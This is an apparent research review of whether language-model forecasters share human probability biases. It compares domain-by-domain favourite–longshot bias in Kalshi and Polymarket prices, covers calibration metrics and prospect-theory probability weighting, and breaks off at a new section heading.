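# Whether language model forecasters inherit human probability biases, and whether this differs by domain

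## Probability biases and how they are measured

The favourite–longshot bias is a systematic error in betting odds and market prices in which bets on unlikely outcomes are overpriced and bets on likely ones are underpriced. A horse with betting odds of 100-to-1 may have true odds of 300-to-1, while the favourite wins somewhat more often than its odds imply. R. M. Griffith described the pattern in 1949 in bets on American horse races. Economists have since found it in many other markets, and its strength depends on the subject of the bet. Large language models now forecast elections, wars and prices. Because they learned from text that people wrote, they may have inherited human errors about probability, and may show those errors most in the subjects where people do.

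Language models misjudge probabilities in regular ways, but the evidence so far only partly supports the idea that they inherit these biases from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the most direct comparison with people, found that models and human forecasters erred in much the same subjects, but it compared only five subject categories. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found a distortion that depended far more on which company made the model than on the subject of the question.

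### Questions, prices and stated numbers

Nearly all of this research uses binary questions, which are settled as Yes or No by a fixed date under written criteria. One example is whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. Informal understandings and one-sided pauses did not count.

Traders buy and sell contracts on yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. A contract pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so by convention people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. But when traders differ in their preferences, the price need not equal their average belief, according to a result by the economist Charles Manski cited in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026). Election markets have beaten polls over long horizons, but *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather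 Markets* (2026) points out that this does not show whether their very low and very high prices are accurate.

A language model forecasts by producing text in response to a prompt, and researchers extract a number from that text. Spiro gave the model only the question and a background description, and required it to reply with one number between 0 and 1 and no explanation. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, gave their model the criteria for the ceasefire question, a forecasting date of 3 December 2025 and summaries of ten news articles from before that date. The model reasoned at length before giving its number. In *AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), several copies of the model search the news independently, a supervising copy looks for disagreements and searches again, and a fixed formula then moves the result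 further from 50%.

The same model can err differently in each of these set-ups. Its forecasts can also vary when the prompt stays the same, because text generation is partly random. For example, it may give 55% on one run and 65% on the next. Alur and colleagues found single runs so unstable that they considered it essential to average over many of them.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single 70% forecast that resolves No doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

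The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. With p for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), it is the average over N questions of the squared difference:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Under the Brier score, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honest forecasts, because if the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

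A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, therefore compares it with the score of someone who states the overall share of Yes outcomes, ȳ, on every question:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

If 40% of questions resolve Yes, that unimaginative benchmark scores 0.24, and a forecaster with a higher Brier score has negative skill.

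Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates calibration. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Of the six domains that Le studied on Kalshi, politics had the best Brier score (0.119) and by far the worst ECE (0.117). Sports had the worst Brier score (0.185) but almost no calibration error (0.008). Political prices were very good at separating events that happened from events that did not, which the Brier score rewards, but they were poorly calibrated. A model with a better Brier score than another may therefore still have the larger bias.

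### Too moderate, too extreme, or leaning towards Yes

To see the direction of an error, researchers fit a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies. The usual one is

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the stated probability, P is the frequency with which such events happen, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. The number b is the calibration slope, and a, the intercept, captures a directional bias.

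The slope b raises the forecast odds to the power b, and the intercept a multiplies them by e^a. A 10% forecast means odds of 1 to 9. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, these become 1 to 27, so the event happens about 3.6% of the time. With b = 0.7, they become roughly 1 to 4.7, and the event happens about 17.7% of the time. With b = 1 and a = −0.5, the odds are multiplied by about 0.61, so events given 50% happen about 38% of the time. A forecaster who leans towards Yes has a negative a, because the stated probabilities are too high.

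| Stated probability | Happens if too moderate (a = 0, b = 1.5) | Happens if too extreme (a = 0, b = 0.7) | Happens if leaning towards Yes (a = −0.5, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 35.6% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 37.8% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 82.3% | 84.5% |

Forecasts that are too moderate, with a slope above 1, show underconfidence, which is the pattern the favourite–longshot bias produces. Forecasts that are too extreme, with a slope below 1, show overconfidence. Psychologists use "overconfidence" more loosely. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes overrating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and holding beliefs with excessive precision. Only excessive precision corresponds to a low slope. Some tests also measure a forecaster's confidence in its own answer, whether Yes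 or No. Ninety per cent confidence in No is a 10% probability of Yes, so a curve that mixes the two scales is meaningless.

The same equation, with estimated values of a and b, can correct forecasts. This is called recalibration, or Platt scaling. For example, Le's slope for Kalshi political contracts a week before resolution turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83% if the intercept is near zero.

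The three errors call for different corrections, but they are easy to confuse. Events given a 30% chance happen 22% of the time for the too-moderate forecaster and 21% of the time for the one that leans towards Yes, so the two look almost identical at that level. They differ clearly only in the upper half of the table, where a forecast of 70% is too low from the moderate forecaster and too high from the Yes-leaning one. Data are scarcer there because most questions resolve No. The share of Yes outcomes on Kalshi runs from 24% in weather to 41% in sports, and it was 28.5% in the test questions of Turtel and colleagues. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports on 160 Polymarket contracts priced at 55 cents or less. Accurate prices implied 60 Yes outcomes, and 50 occurred. The paper describes this as consistent with the favourite–longshot bias but too little data to establish it. Even ten times as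 many low-priced contracts could not, on their own, rule out a general lean towards Yes, which would also make low prices too high.

Excess moderation can also be mistaken for a directional bias. A common measure of directional bias, which Spiro uses, is the average of forecast minus outcome. A forecaster with no lean (a = 0) and a slope of 1.5 might state 20% on eighty questions and 80% on twenty. The average forecast is 32%, but only about 27% of the events happen. The average error of +5 points looks like a lean towards Yes, but it comes entirely from excess moderation on mostly unlikely events. On such questions, a lean towards No can also be mistaken for skill. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) attributed the apparent success of its simplest forecaster, built on Google's older PaLM 2 model, to a probable habit of giving low probabilities.

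Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show the direction of a bias, because it discards the sign of each gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Suppose three forecasters each state 30% on half their questions and 70% on the rest. The events happen 20% and 80% of the time for the first (too moderate), 40% and 60% for the second (too extreme), and 20% and 60% for the third (leaning towards Yes). All three have an ECE of 0.10. A study that reports only ECE can therefore show that a model is miscalibrated, but not whether its bias matches that of bettors, is the opposite, or is neither.

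A low slope is also hard to interpret because noise alone can produce it. A forecaster might know that every event is a fair coin flip but state probabilities that vary randomly between 40% and 60%. The flips given 60% would come up heads half the time, as would those given 40%, so the forecaster would look overconfident without holding any mistaken belief. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three earlier studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data. People looked too moderate when the researchers averaged stated probabilities at each level of objective probability, but too extreme when they calculated the observed frequency at each level of stated probability. *From a Measure of Confidence* describes their model, which adds random error to a true degree of confidence on the log-odds scale.

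The recalibration equation conditions on the stated probability, so it turns noise into apparent overconfidence. If well-founded log-odds vary across questions with variance V and the noise has variance W, the fitted slope is roughly V/(V + W). Noise with half the standard deviation of the well-founded log-odds gives a slope of about 0.8. The same noise lowers the slope only slightly where questions range from near-impossible to near-certain, but lowers it a lot where they are all close to even odds. Two domains can therefore show different slopes even if the forecaster treats them alike. Averaging repeated runs of a model removes part of the noise, so the slope from a single run is not comparable with the slope from an average of ten either.

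### What it would mean to inherit a bias

It is unclear whether the favourite–longshot bias reflects a mistaken belief that a language model could inherit. Le lists several kinds of explanation for the bias, including a taste for risk, misperception of small probabilities, disagreement among traders, and trading costs. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* adds that the balance between private information and noise can change the bias as an event approaches. If people misperceive small chances, the mistake should show in what they write, and a model could learn it. If they know the odds and simply enjoy betting on long shots, the bias may appear only in prices.

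In the most literal kind of inheritance, a model absorbs beliefs about chance from the mostly human writing it learns to predict during pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, offer the best experimental support for this possibility. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example instructions and answers that had been used to turn each into an assistant. They trained each model separately on each set, then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. However, the models were small by current standards, and the tests compared answers to paired prompts rather than forecasts of real events. If models absorb forecasting biases from text, they should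 err in the same direction as people in each domain, even before any later training and without seeing a market price.

A model can also copy human forecasts. An agent that searches the web may find the market price for the question it is working on, or the community prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site that publishes a median of its users' forecasts weighted towards recent ones. A model that simply repeats the price will have exactly the market's a and b, whatever caused them. Prices can also enter through training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes small models trained on 512 of Polymarket's busiest questions, with the current price used in place of the true probability. In a simulation in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), market predictions had the least random variation and the most bias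 as training targets, while final outcomes had the most random variation and the least bias. If models copy, their biases should match the market's in every domain, most closely where they rely most on the price. Researchers can easily test for copying during research by hiding the price, which should weaken the match.

The main alternative explanation to inheritance is post-training, the later stage in which companies shape a model into a helpful assistant. Alur and colleagues report that models hedge towards 50%, and suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 put the chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month at 98%, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknowns. Multiplying the log-odds of their forecasts by √3, which moves 60% to about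 67%, improved the Brier score on one set of questions from 0.114 to 0.108. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to a different system's forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154. So hedging occurs in some forecasting systems but is not a general trait of language models, and its link to human feedback remains a conjecture.

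Cho and Koshiyama give more direct evidence that post-training matters. They asked 16 models for the chance of success in 60 everyday scenarios and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. The total was above 100 for fourteen models and below 100 for the other two, both from Anthropic. They also compared eleven models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the total in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41. The model accounted for 35% of the variation in the total, and the domain for under 4%. The distortion disappeared when a scenario stated the odds. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 optimism, but it is closer to a lean towards whichever outcome the question names, and so towards Yes. A model that answers 80 for success and 20 for failure has a total of 100, even if 80 is too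 optimistic.

This is in tension with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that pretraining dominates. But the two experiments measured different things, and swapping one instruction set for another is a smaller change than a company's whole post-training. The training reward alone can alter calibration. Turtel and colleagues trained one model on the same questions under five proper scoring rules, all of which in theory reward honest probabilities. The model's ECE was 0.110 before training and between 0.043 and 0.095 afterward. They ran most of the rules only once, so chance may explain some of the spread. If habits from training cause the errors, the errors should be similar in every domain, differ between companies' models, and have no particular relation to human errors.

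Missing information is a less obvious explanation for apparent bias. Forecasters who know they have little information can stay calibrated by keeping close to the base rate, but averaging forecasts based on different evidence can give a probability that is not extreme enough. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each hold one independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Such averages have a slope above 1, as a longshot bias does, even though nobody has misjudged the evidence. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) worked out how far to push these averages towards the extremes, depending on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A model that does not account for how much information it lacks will make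 other errors, such as treating a stalled plan as still going ahead. If missing information is the cause, errors should be largest in domains where the decisive news is recent or hard to find, and should shrink when the model gets better search.

Missing information also complicates any test for inheritance. Human forecasters and language models may lack the same facts about the same subjects, and both answer questions that people chose to ask, often about dramatic events that then fail to happen. Either could make their errors match across domains even if the model had learned nothing about probability from people. Inheritance would also produce matching errors, so identifying their source requires an intervention, such as hiding the market price, adding the news or testing the model before post-training.

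## How human bias varies by domain: prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Testing whether language models inherit human biases requires measuring those biases in each domain. Betting prices are the largest source of data for this, but an imperfect one, because a price can differ from the true probability even when every trader judges that probability correctly.

### Why long shots cost too much

Later racetrack studies found Griffith's pattern in larger samples. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* summarises Ali (1977), which found, in more than 20,000 horse races, that the odds overstated low chances of winning and understated high ones. Economists have proposed several causes, only some of which could apply to a forecaster with no money at stake.

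Some bettors may like risk enough to pay 5 cents for a contract worth $1 if a horse wins, even though they know its chance is 3%. Others may pay 5 cents because they believe the chance is 5%. If asked for a probability instead of a bet, the first group could answer 3%, but the second would still say 5%. A forecaster that stakes no money, such as a language model, could share only the second group's misjudgement.

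Disagreement among traders can also move a price away from their average belief. In a model by Manski, traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) note in *Makers or Takers* that in this model a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 10 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Under other assumptions about how much traders stake, the price equals the average belief. A single forecaster's probability isn't set by trading, so disagreement cannot distort it in this way.

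Differences in information can have a similar effect. If the people selling cheap contracts know more than the buyers, the buyers lose money even if they have no bias about small probabilities. A forecaster that is missing the same facts as the buyers may make some of the same errors without having such a bias.

The mechanics of trading can produce the bias too. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and the contract settles in a year. A No contract pays a dollar at settlement if the event doesn't happen. If traders could earn 4% elsewhere, No is worth only about 94 cents today, which leaves Yes at about 6 cents. The price of Yes is then three times the probability, even though nobody has misjudged the probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from contracts whose outcome is nearly certain, then divides other prices by it to test whether the delay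 explains poor calibration far from settlement. Trading fees can also discourage people from correcting a price. Neither problem would affect a forecaster that doesn't trade, unless it copied the market price.

Traders may also lean towards Yes. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found that Kalshi traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. This bias is directional, but when most of the events are unlikely, it also makes cheap Yes contracts overpriced. A language model could share the bias if it comes from believing that events people ask about tend to happen.

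### Six subjects on Kalshi

Le gives the most detailed breakdown by subject. The data cover 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket through 2025. For each of six subjects on Kalshi, Le estimated the calibration slope at nine lengths of time before contracts closed, using prices between 5 and 95 cents. The table shows five of these nine times. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%.

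| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

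Political prices were too moderate at every distance from the close except between one and three hours before it, when the slope was 0.93. Le attributes this exception to an unusual mix of contracts. In that window, 63% of the trades were in contracts about the Trump administration, and those contracts had a slope of 1.08. The rest had large errors in opposite directions. Sports prices were close to calibrated during about the last week before the close and increasingly too moderate further out. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days and too moderate before that.

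The same price can therefore imply different probabilities. For political contracts a week before close, the slope is 1.83, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope is 0.69, so the same price implies about 64%. Both figures assume an intercept of zero. The political intercepts average almost exactly zero but are typically about 0.2 above or below that, which puts the political figure anywhere from 79% to 85%. The average weather intercept is −0.15, which would lower the weather figure to about 61%. A second method, which doesn't assume a particular curve shape, gave the same ordering. Across all horizons, contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

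Le suggests a different explanation for each subject. Political traders hold strong opposing convictions, and heavy trading on both sides may keep prices near the middle. Weather traders may overreact to the latest forecast. Sports traders see a steady flow of scores and injury reports, which leaves less to disagree about. The data do not test these explanations. If Le is right about politics, the largest human bias in the table comes from disagreement between traders, a mechanism that a single model lacks.

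### Large trades and noisy estimates

The political slope was higher for larger trades: 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since people who know more should be willing to stake more. The gap appeared in all nine time windows and averaged 0.53, so it did not arise simply because large trades came at longer horizons. When Le resampled whole events instead of individual trades, the uncertainty interval for the gap widened to 0.12–1.80 but still excluded zero. No other subject on Kalshi showed a clear gap.

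Le also weighted each trade in the table by its number of contracts, so large trades count for more. Counting every trade equally lowers the political slope by 0.33 on average. Between two days and a week before the close, the slope drops from 1.83 to 1.29, and the 70-cent political contract implies a 75% chance instead of 83%. The smaller correction is probably the better guide to what a typical political bettor believes. A model trained on human writing learns from many people, with no extra weight for those who bet the most.

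The estimates are also less precise than they look from the number of trades, because all the trades on one election depend on the same result. Allowing for this made Le's standard errors roughly 50 times larger, and the political trades came from only about 850 separate events. In a model that takes the uncertainty into account, about half of the raw variation in slopes was estimation noise. Political slopes were 0.11 above the average for the six subjects, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.15. Weather and entertainment were 0.07 and 0.06 below it, and sports, crypto and finance did not differ clearly from it. The differences that a language model might reproduce are therefore much smaller than those in the table.

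The political result also holds on Polymarket. Averaged over seven time windows, the slope there was 1.45, against 1.61 on Kalshi. Sports and crypto both averaged 1.06. Le left out the last three hours because Polymarket's timestamps are too imprecise, and could not compare weather because Polymarket had too few weather markets. Two other results were weaker on Polymarket. The gap between large and small political trades was smaller and could be due to chance, and political prices more than a month before the close had a slope of only 1.08, against 1.73 on Kalshi. Political bettors seem to price too moderately on both exchanges, but to different degrees.

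### Returns on cheap and expensive contracts

Bürgi and colleagues measured the bias on Kalshi by what buyers earned. They followed 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, recording the last price each day for up to ten days before the close. Counting both the Yes and No sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of the money they spent, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

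Those losses sound larger than the underlying errors. A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is wrong by only two percentage points, but it loses 40% of the buyer's money. A 95-cent contract that pays out 98% of the time is wrong by three points and earns about 3%. A regression of profit on price for Yes contracts shows the size of the error more directly:

profit in cents = −1.74 + 0.034 × price in cents

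A Yes contract at 5 cents lost about 1.6 cents on average, one at 95 cents gained about 1.5, and one at 51 cents broke even. This symmetry suggests excess moderation, with prices too close to 50 cents, because a general lean towards Yes would have made contracts lose money at 50 cents as well. Near both ends of the price scale, the pattern corresponds to a calibration slope of about 1.13, far below Le's figures for politics.

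The bias affected both sides of the trade, but takers lost more than makers. On Kalshi, a maker posts an offer and a taker accepts it. Makers lost 9.64% on the average contract and takers lost 31.46%. Takers paid a fee, which was about 7% of the price of a 5-cent contract. Makers paid no fee in this period but also lost money on cheap contracts, so fees cannot fully explain the losses.

To find out what else was needed, Bürgi and colleagues built a model of the market in which traders disagree and each tries to maximise expected profit. For an event with true probability q, the traders' average belief is

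average belief = q + β × (0.5 − q)

where β measures how far beliefs are pulled towards 50%. The best fits had β between 0.06 and 0.12. With β at 0.09, traders on average give a 5% event a chance of about 9%. Without any such pull, the model predicts that makers earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened.

This is the best evidence from these markets that part of the bias is a mistaken belief. It also gives a rough idea of how large an inherited bias would be. A language model that shared exactly this error would have a calibration slope between about 1.1 and 1.3. However, the result depends on a model in which traders have the same spread of opinion about every event and no taste for risk. Bürgi and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption drives the prediction about makers. As for the second, if some traders enjoy long shots, the fitting procedure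 can only account for them by raising β.

The bias may also be shrinking. The price coefficient, 0.034 overall, was 0.048 in 2024 and 0.021 in the first months of 2025, although the 2025 estimate is imprecise.

### Polymarket, and the problem of what to count

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket up to March 2026. Their results for cheap contracts depend on how the contracts are grouped and weighted. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight. They lost 19.3% when every dollar had equal weight, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gain. When the researchers grouped related contracts into events and gave each event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

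The reversal comes from events that list many contracts. An election with thirty possible winners counts thirty times in the first calculation and once in the last, and cheap contracts did worse in such events. The losses per dollar were larger because people spent the most on long shots in events where long shots did badly. Contracts at 90 cents or more made a small profit under all three methods, so the underpricing of favourites on Polymarket is more consistent than the overpricing of long shots.

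The results for each subject also depend on the method. The table compares them with those from the two Kalshi studies. In Bürgi and colleagues' results, a larger coefficient means a stronger favourite–longshot bias. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Subject | Kalshi slope, 2 days to a week out (Le) | Kalshi price coefficient (Bürgi and colleagues) | Polymarket return under 10 cents, contracts weighted equally (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | The same, dollars weighted equally |
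|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.83 | 0.022* | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | 1.12 | 0.058 | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | 1.07 | 0.032 | −3%* | −72% |
| Weather | 1.20 | 0.031 | −25% | +25% |
| Entertainment or culture | 1.07 | 0.020* | −26% | −19%* |
| Sports | 1.04 | not given | +2%* | +18%* |

The studies' most important disagreement is about politics. Le found by far the largest bias there, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found a large one, and Bürgi and colleagues found a weak one. The time before the close explains little of this difference, because Le's political slopes were also well above 1 within the last ten days. Weighting probably explains more. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day however much people traded it, and the bias on Kalshi was concentrated in large trades. Two-thirds of the prices in their sample were also below 10 cents or above 90, while Le excluded everything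 below 5 and above 95. Finally, their political estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible both with no bias and with nearly twice the average bias on Kalshi.

Their regressions also suggest that the political error has a different form. The equation for politics implies that Yes contracts were slightly too expensive at every price up to 87 cents, and the equation for entertainment implies that they were too expensive at all prices. This looks more like a lean towards Yes than excess moderation. It fits Bartlett's finding, but Le's political intercepts show no such lean on average. Someone comparing a language model with political bettors would therefore need to check the slope and the intercept separately, since the results for human bettors differ on which of them is wrong.

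Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether fees, inexperience or the cash needed to place bets could explain the bias. Cheap contracts lost money in markets with no reported fees, and accounts at every level of experience lost money on them. Losses were no smaller where Polymarket's rules reduce the cash needed to bet against several long shots at once. These factors do not seem to explain the bias on their own, although the comparisons are between different markets and cannot show cause.

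They found less support for a taste for risk as an explanation. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying long shots made 27% of the next month's purchases of cheap contracts, but lost about as much per dollar as everyone else (22% versus 20%). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because two people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return whether they love risk or have misjudged the odds.

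Misperception also explains these prices only in part. Contracts priced from about 5 to 50 cents paid out less often than their prices implied, and those priced above 50 cents paid out more often, as the theory predicts. The error reached about 6 percentage points at 35 to 40 cents and 7 points at 60 to 65 cents. But below 10 cents it was never much more than half a point, and its direction varied. According to theories of misperception, distortion should be greatest for very unlikely events. Errors in percentage points would be smaller at such low prices, but not this small. The errors in the middle of the price range correspond to a slope of roughly 1.5. At 1.17 cents, the average price of a cheap contract, that slope would imply a 0.13% chance of paying out, but about 0.94% of these contracts did. A single slope therefore describes these prices poorly, and a study's result depends on the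 range of prices it includes.

### Weather: favourites that cost too much

Short-range weather markets show the opposite error, overpricing favorites. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* covers contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Each contract pays out if the high falls within a particular range. Between 1 and 12 hours before the hottest part of the day, ranges priced at 75 to 95 cents won much less often than their prices implied. Six hours before, the gap was about 10 percentage points. Low-priced ranges were overpriced only 30 to 48 hours ahead, and by less than one point.

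This agrees with Le's result for Kalshi, although the exchange, contracts and period were different. Le's last-hour slope of 0.69 implies that an 80-cent weather contract pays out about 72% of the time, a gap of 8 points. The match is only approximate because one study counts time back from the hottest part of the day and the other from the contract's close. Still, the two independent datasets both suggest that people become overconfident about the weather shortly before it happens.

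The two return studies seem to contradict this, since both found that cheap weather contracts lost money under at least one method. Price range and timing can explain most of the conflict. Le's slope leaves out prices below 5 cents, where many of the cheap contracts in the other studies lie. Traders can overpay for a 2-cent temperature range two days ahead and for the favourite on the day itself. On Polymarket, cheap weather contracts returned −25% with contracts weighted equally and +25% with dollars weighted equally, which is a reason not to treat weather as having one human bias.

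The effect on overall accuracy was small. A flexible recalibration curve fitted to the earlier months did not significantly improve the forecasts for July 2026, because most prices were close to calibrated and only the few high ones were badly wrong. Betting against every overpriced favourite that month would have made about 51% after fees (uncertainty interval 2% to 103%), but this estimate is based on only 184 trades and assumes average prices that a real trader might not have obtained.

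### Sport: calibrated, biased or reversed

Sports prices are close to calibrated for most of a game. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Slopes were close to 1 from four hours to half an hour before the end of the game. In the last ten minutes they rose to 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey, where contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Le's slope of 1.10 for the last hour is compatible with this, because it averages the final minutes with the better-calibrated ones before them.

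Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay for insurance late in the game. The way the study counts time may also contribute. If a losing hockey team equalises and the game goes into overtime, trades made before the equaliser no longer fall within the last ten minutes. The remaining trades in that window come mostly from games in which the losing team failed to catch up. Traders could not have known which games those would be, so even fair prices would look too moderate.

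In the late pattern, unlikely outcomes get too much weight, which matches the usual human tendency, although Moshrefi also describes it as the reverse. The fitted curve has an exponent above 1 because it uses contracts' prices to predict how often they pay out, whereas laboratory studies use an outcome's probability to predict how much weight people give it. Swapping the curve's two axes replaces the exponent with its reciprocal, which is below 1, as in the laboratory.

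Combining well-priced bets can bring the bias back. A parlay is a single bet that several things will all happen. Moshrefi compared the prices of parlays across different games with the product of the individual prices. The typical parlay of two to four games cost about what that product implied, but the typical eight-game parlay cost 7% more and the typical eleven-game parlay cost 31% more. The individual prices came from the well-calibrated part of the game, so the extra cost arose when traders priced the combination. Sellers may have added a markup, or buyers may have wanted a small chance of a large payout or misjudged how quickly the chance of winning shrinks as games are added. Of these explanations, only misjudgement could also apply to a forecaster with nothing at stake.

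In some sports the bias reverses, and favourites are overpriced. Moshrefi cites earlier studies that found this in bets on who wins baseball and hockey games. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) found it on a football betting exchange, both before and during matches. Newall and Cortis (2021), in *Are sports bettors biased toward longshots, favorites, or both?*, reviewed this literature and concluded that early work on horse racing had made the longshot bias seem more dominant than it is. They propose that the average sports bettor is biased toward both longshots and favourites. If so, which bias appears in prices may depend on which bets are offered.

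Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, compared two betting markets on the same large set of European football matches. Ordinary odds on a home win, an away win or a draw showed a strong favourite–longshot bias. Asian handicap odds, which give the weaker team a head start in goals, produced efficient forecasts. The two markets may attract different bettors, but they covered the same matches, so the subject alone cannot have caused the bias. A language model that has learned about football from human writing could therefore match one market and not the other, and whether it appeared to share "human bias in sport" would depend on which odds the researcher chose for the comparison.

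## Gambles with stated odds: do models overweight small probabilities?

Market prices mix beliefs about probability with tastes, information and trading costs. A simple gamble removes most of these complications. If a model must choose between $10 for certain and a 5% chance of $100, the only error it can make about the probability is to give the stated 5% too much or too little weight. Overweighting small probabilities is one proposed cause of overpriced long shots, so if models learned this bias from human writing, it should show up in their choices.

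Models that calculate before they answer show little sign of overweighting small probabilities, while those that don't calculate distort the odds in different directions.

### The weighting function

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The usual formula for the weight comes from their 1992 revision:

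w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, but if it is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The classic human estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, is the median from an experiment with 25 graduate students.

At p = 5%, p^γ is 0.161 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.969. Their sum, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.222. A 5% chance gets a weight of 0.161/1.222, or 13.2%, and a 95% chance gets a weight of 0.969/1.222, or 79.3%. The weight equals the probability at about 34%, and an even chance gets a weight of 42%.

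This resembles the favourite–longshot bias. Someone who gave 13.2% and 79.3% as forecasts for these events would have a calibration slope of about 1.8. With γ at 0.8, the slope would be about 1.3. But decision weights differ from forecasts, because a person can know that a chance is 5% and still choose as if it were 13%.

### Recovering the function from choices

Experimenters start by finding a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the subject finds as attractive as the gamble. A subject who would take $11 instead of a 5% chance of $100, but not $9, has a certainty equivalent of about $10, twice the gamble's expected value of $5.

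That $10 could reflect how people value money as well as how they weight probabilities. Prospect theory gives a gain of x dollars the value x^α, with a median human α of 0.88. With γ = 0.61, the probability weight is 0.132 and the gamble is worth 100 × 0.132^(1/0.88), or about $10. A subject with α = 1 and a weight of 0.10 would give the same answer. Experimenters therefore vary both the payoffs and the probabilities, then find the α and γ that best fit all the answers. Losses get their own α and γ, plus a multiplier for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

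### Gains and losses in earlier models

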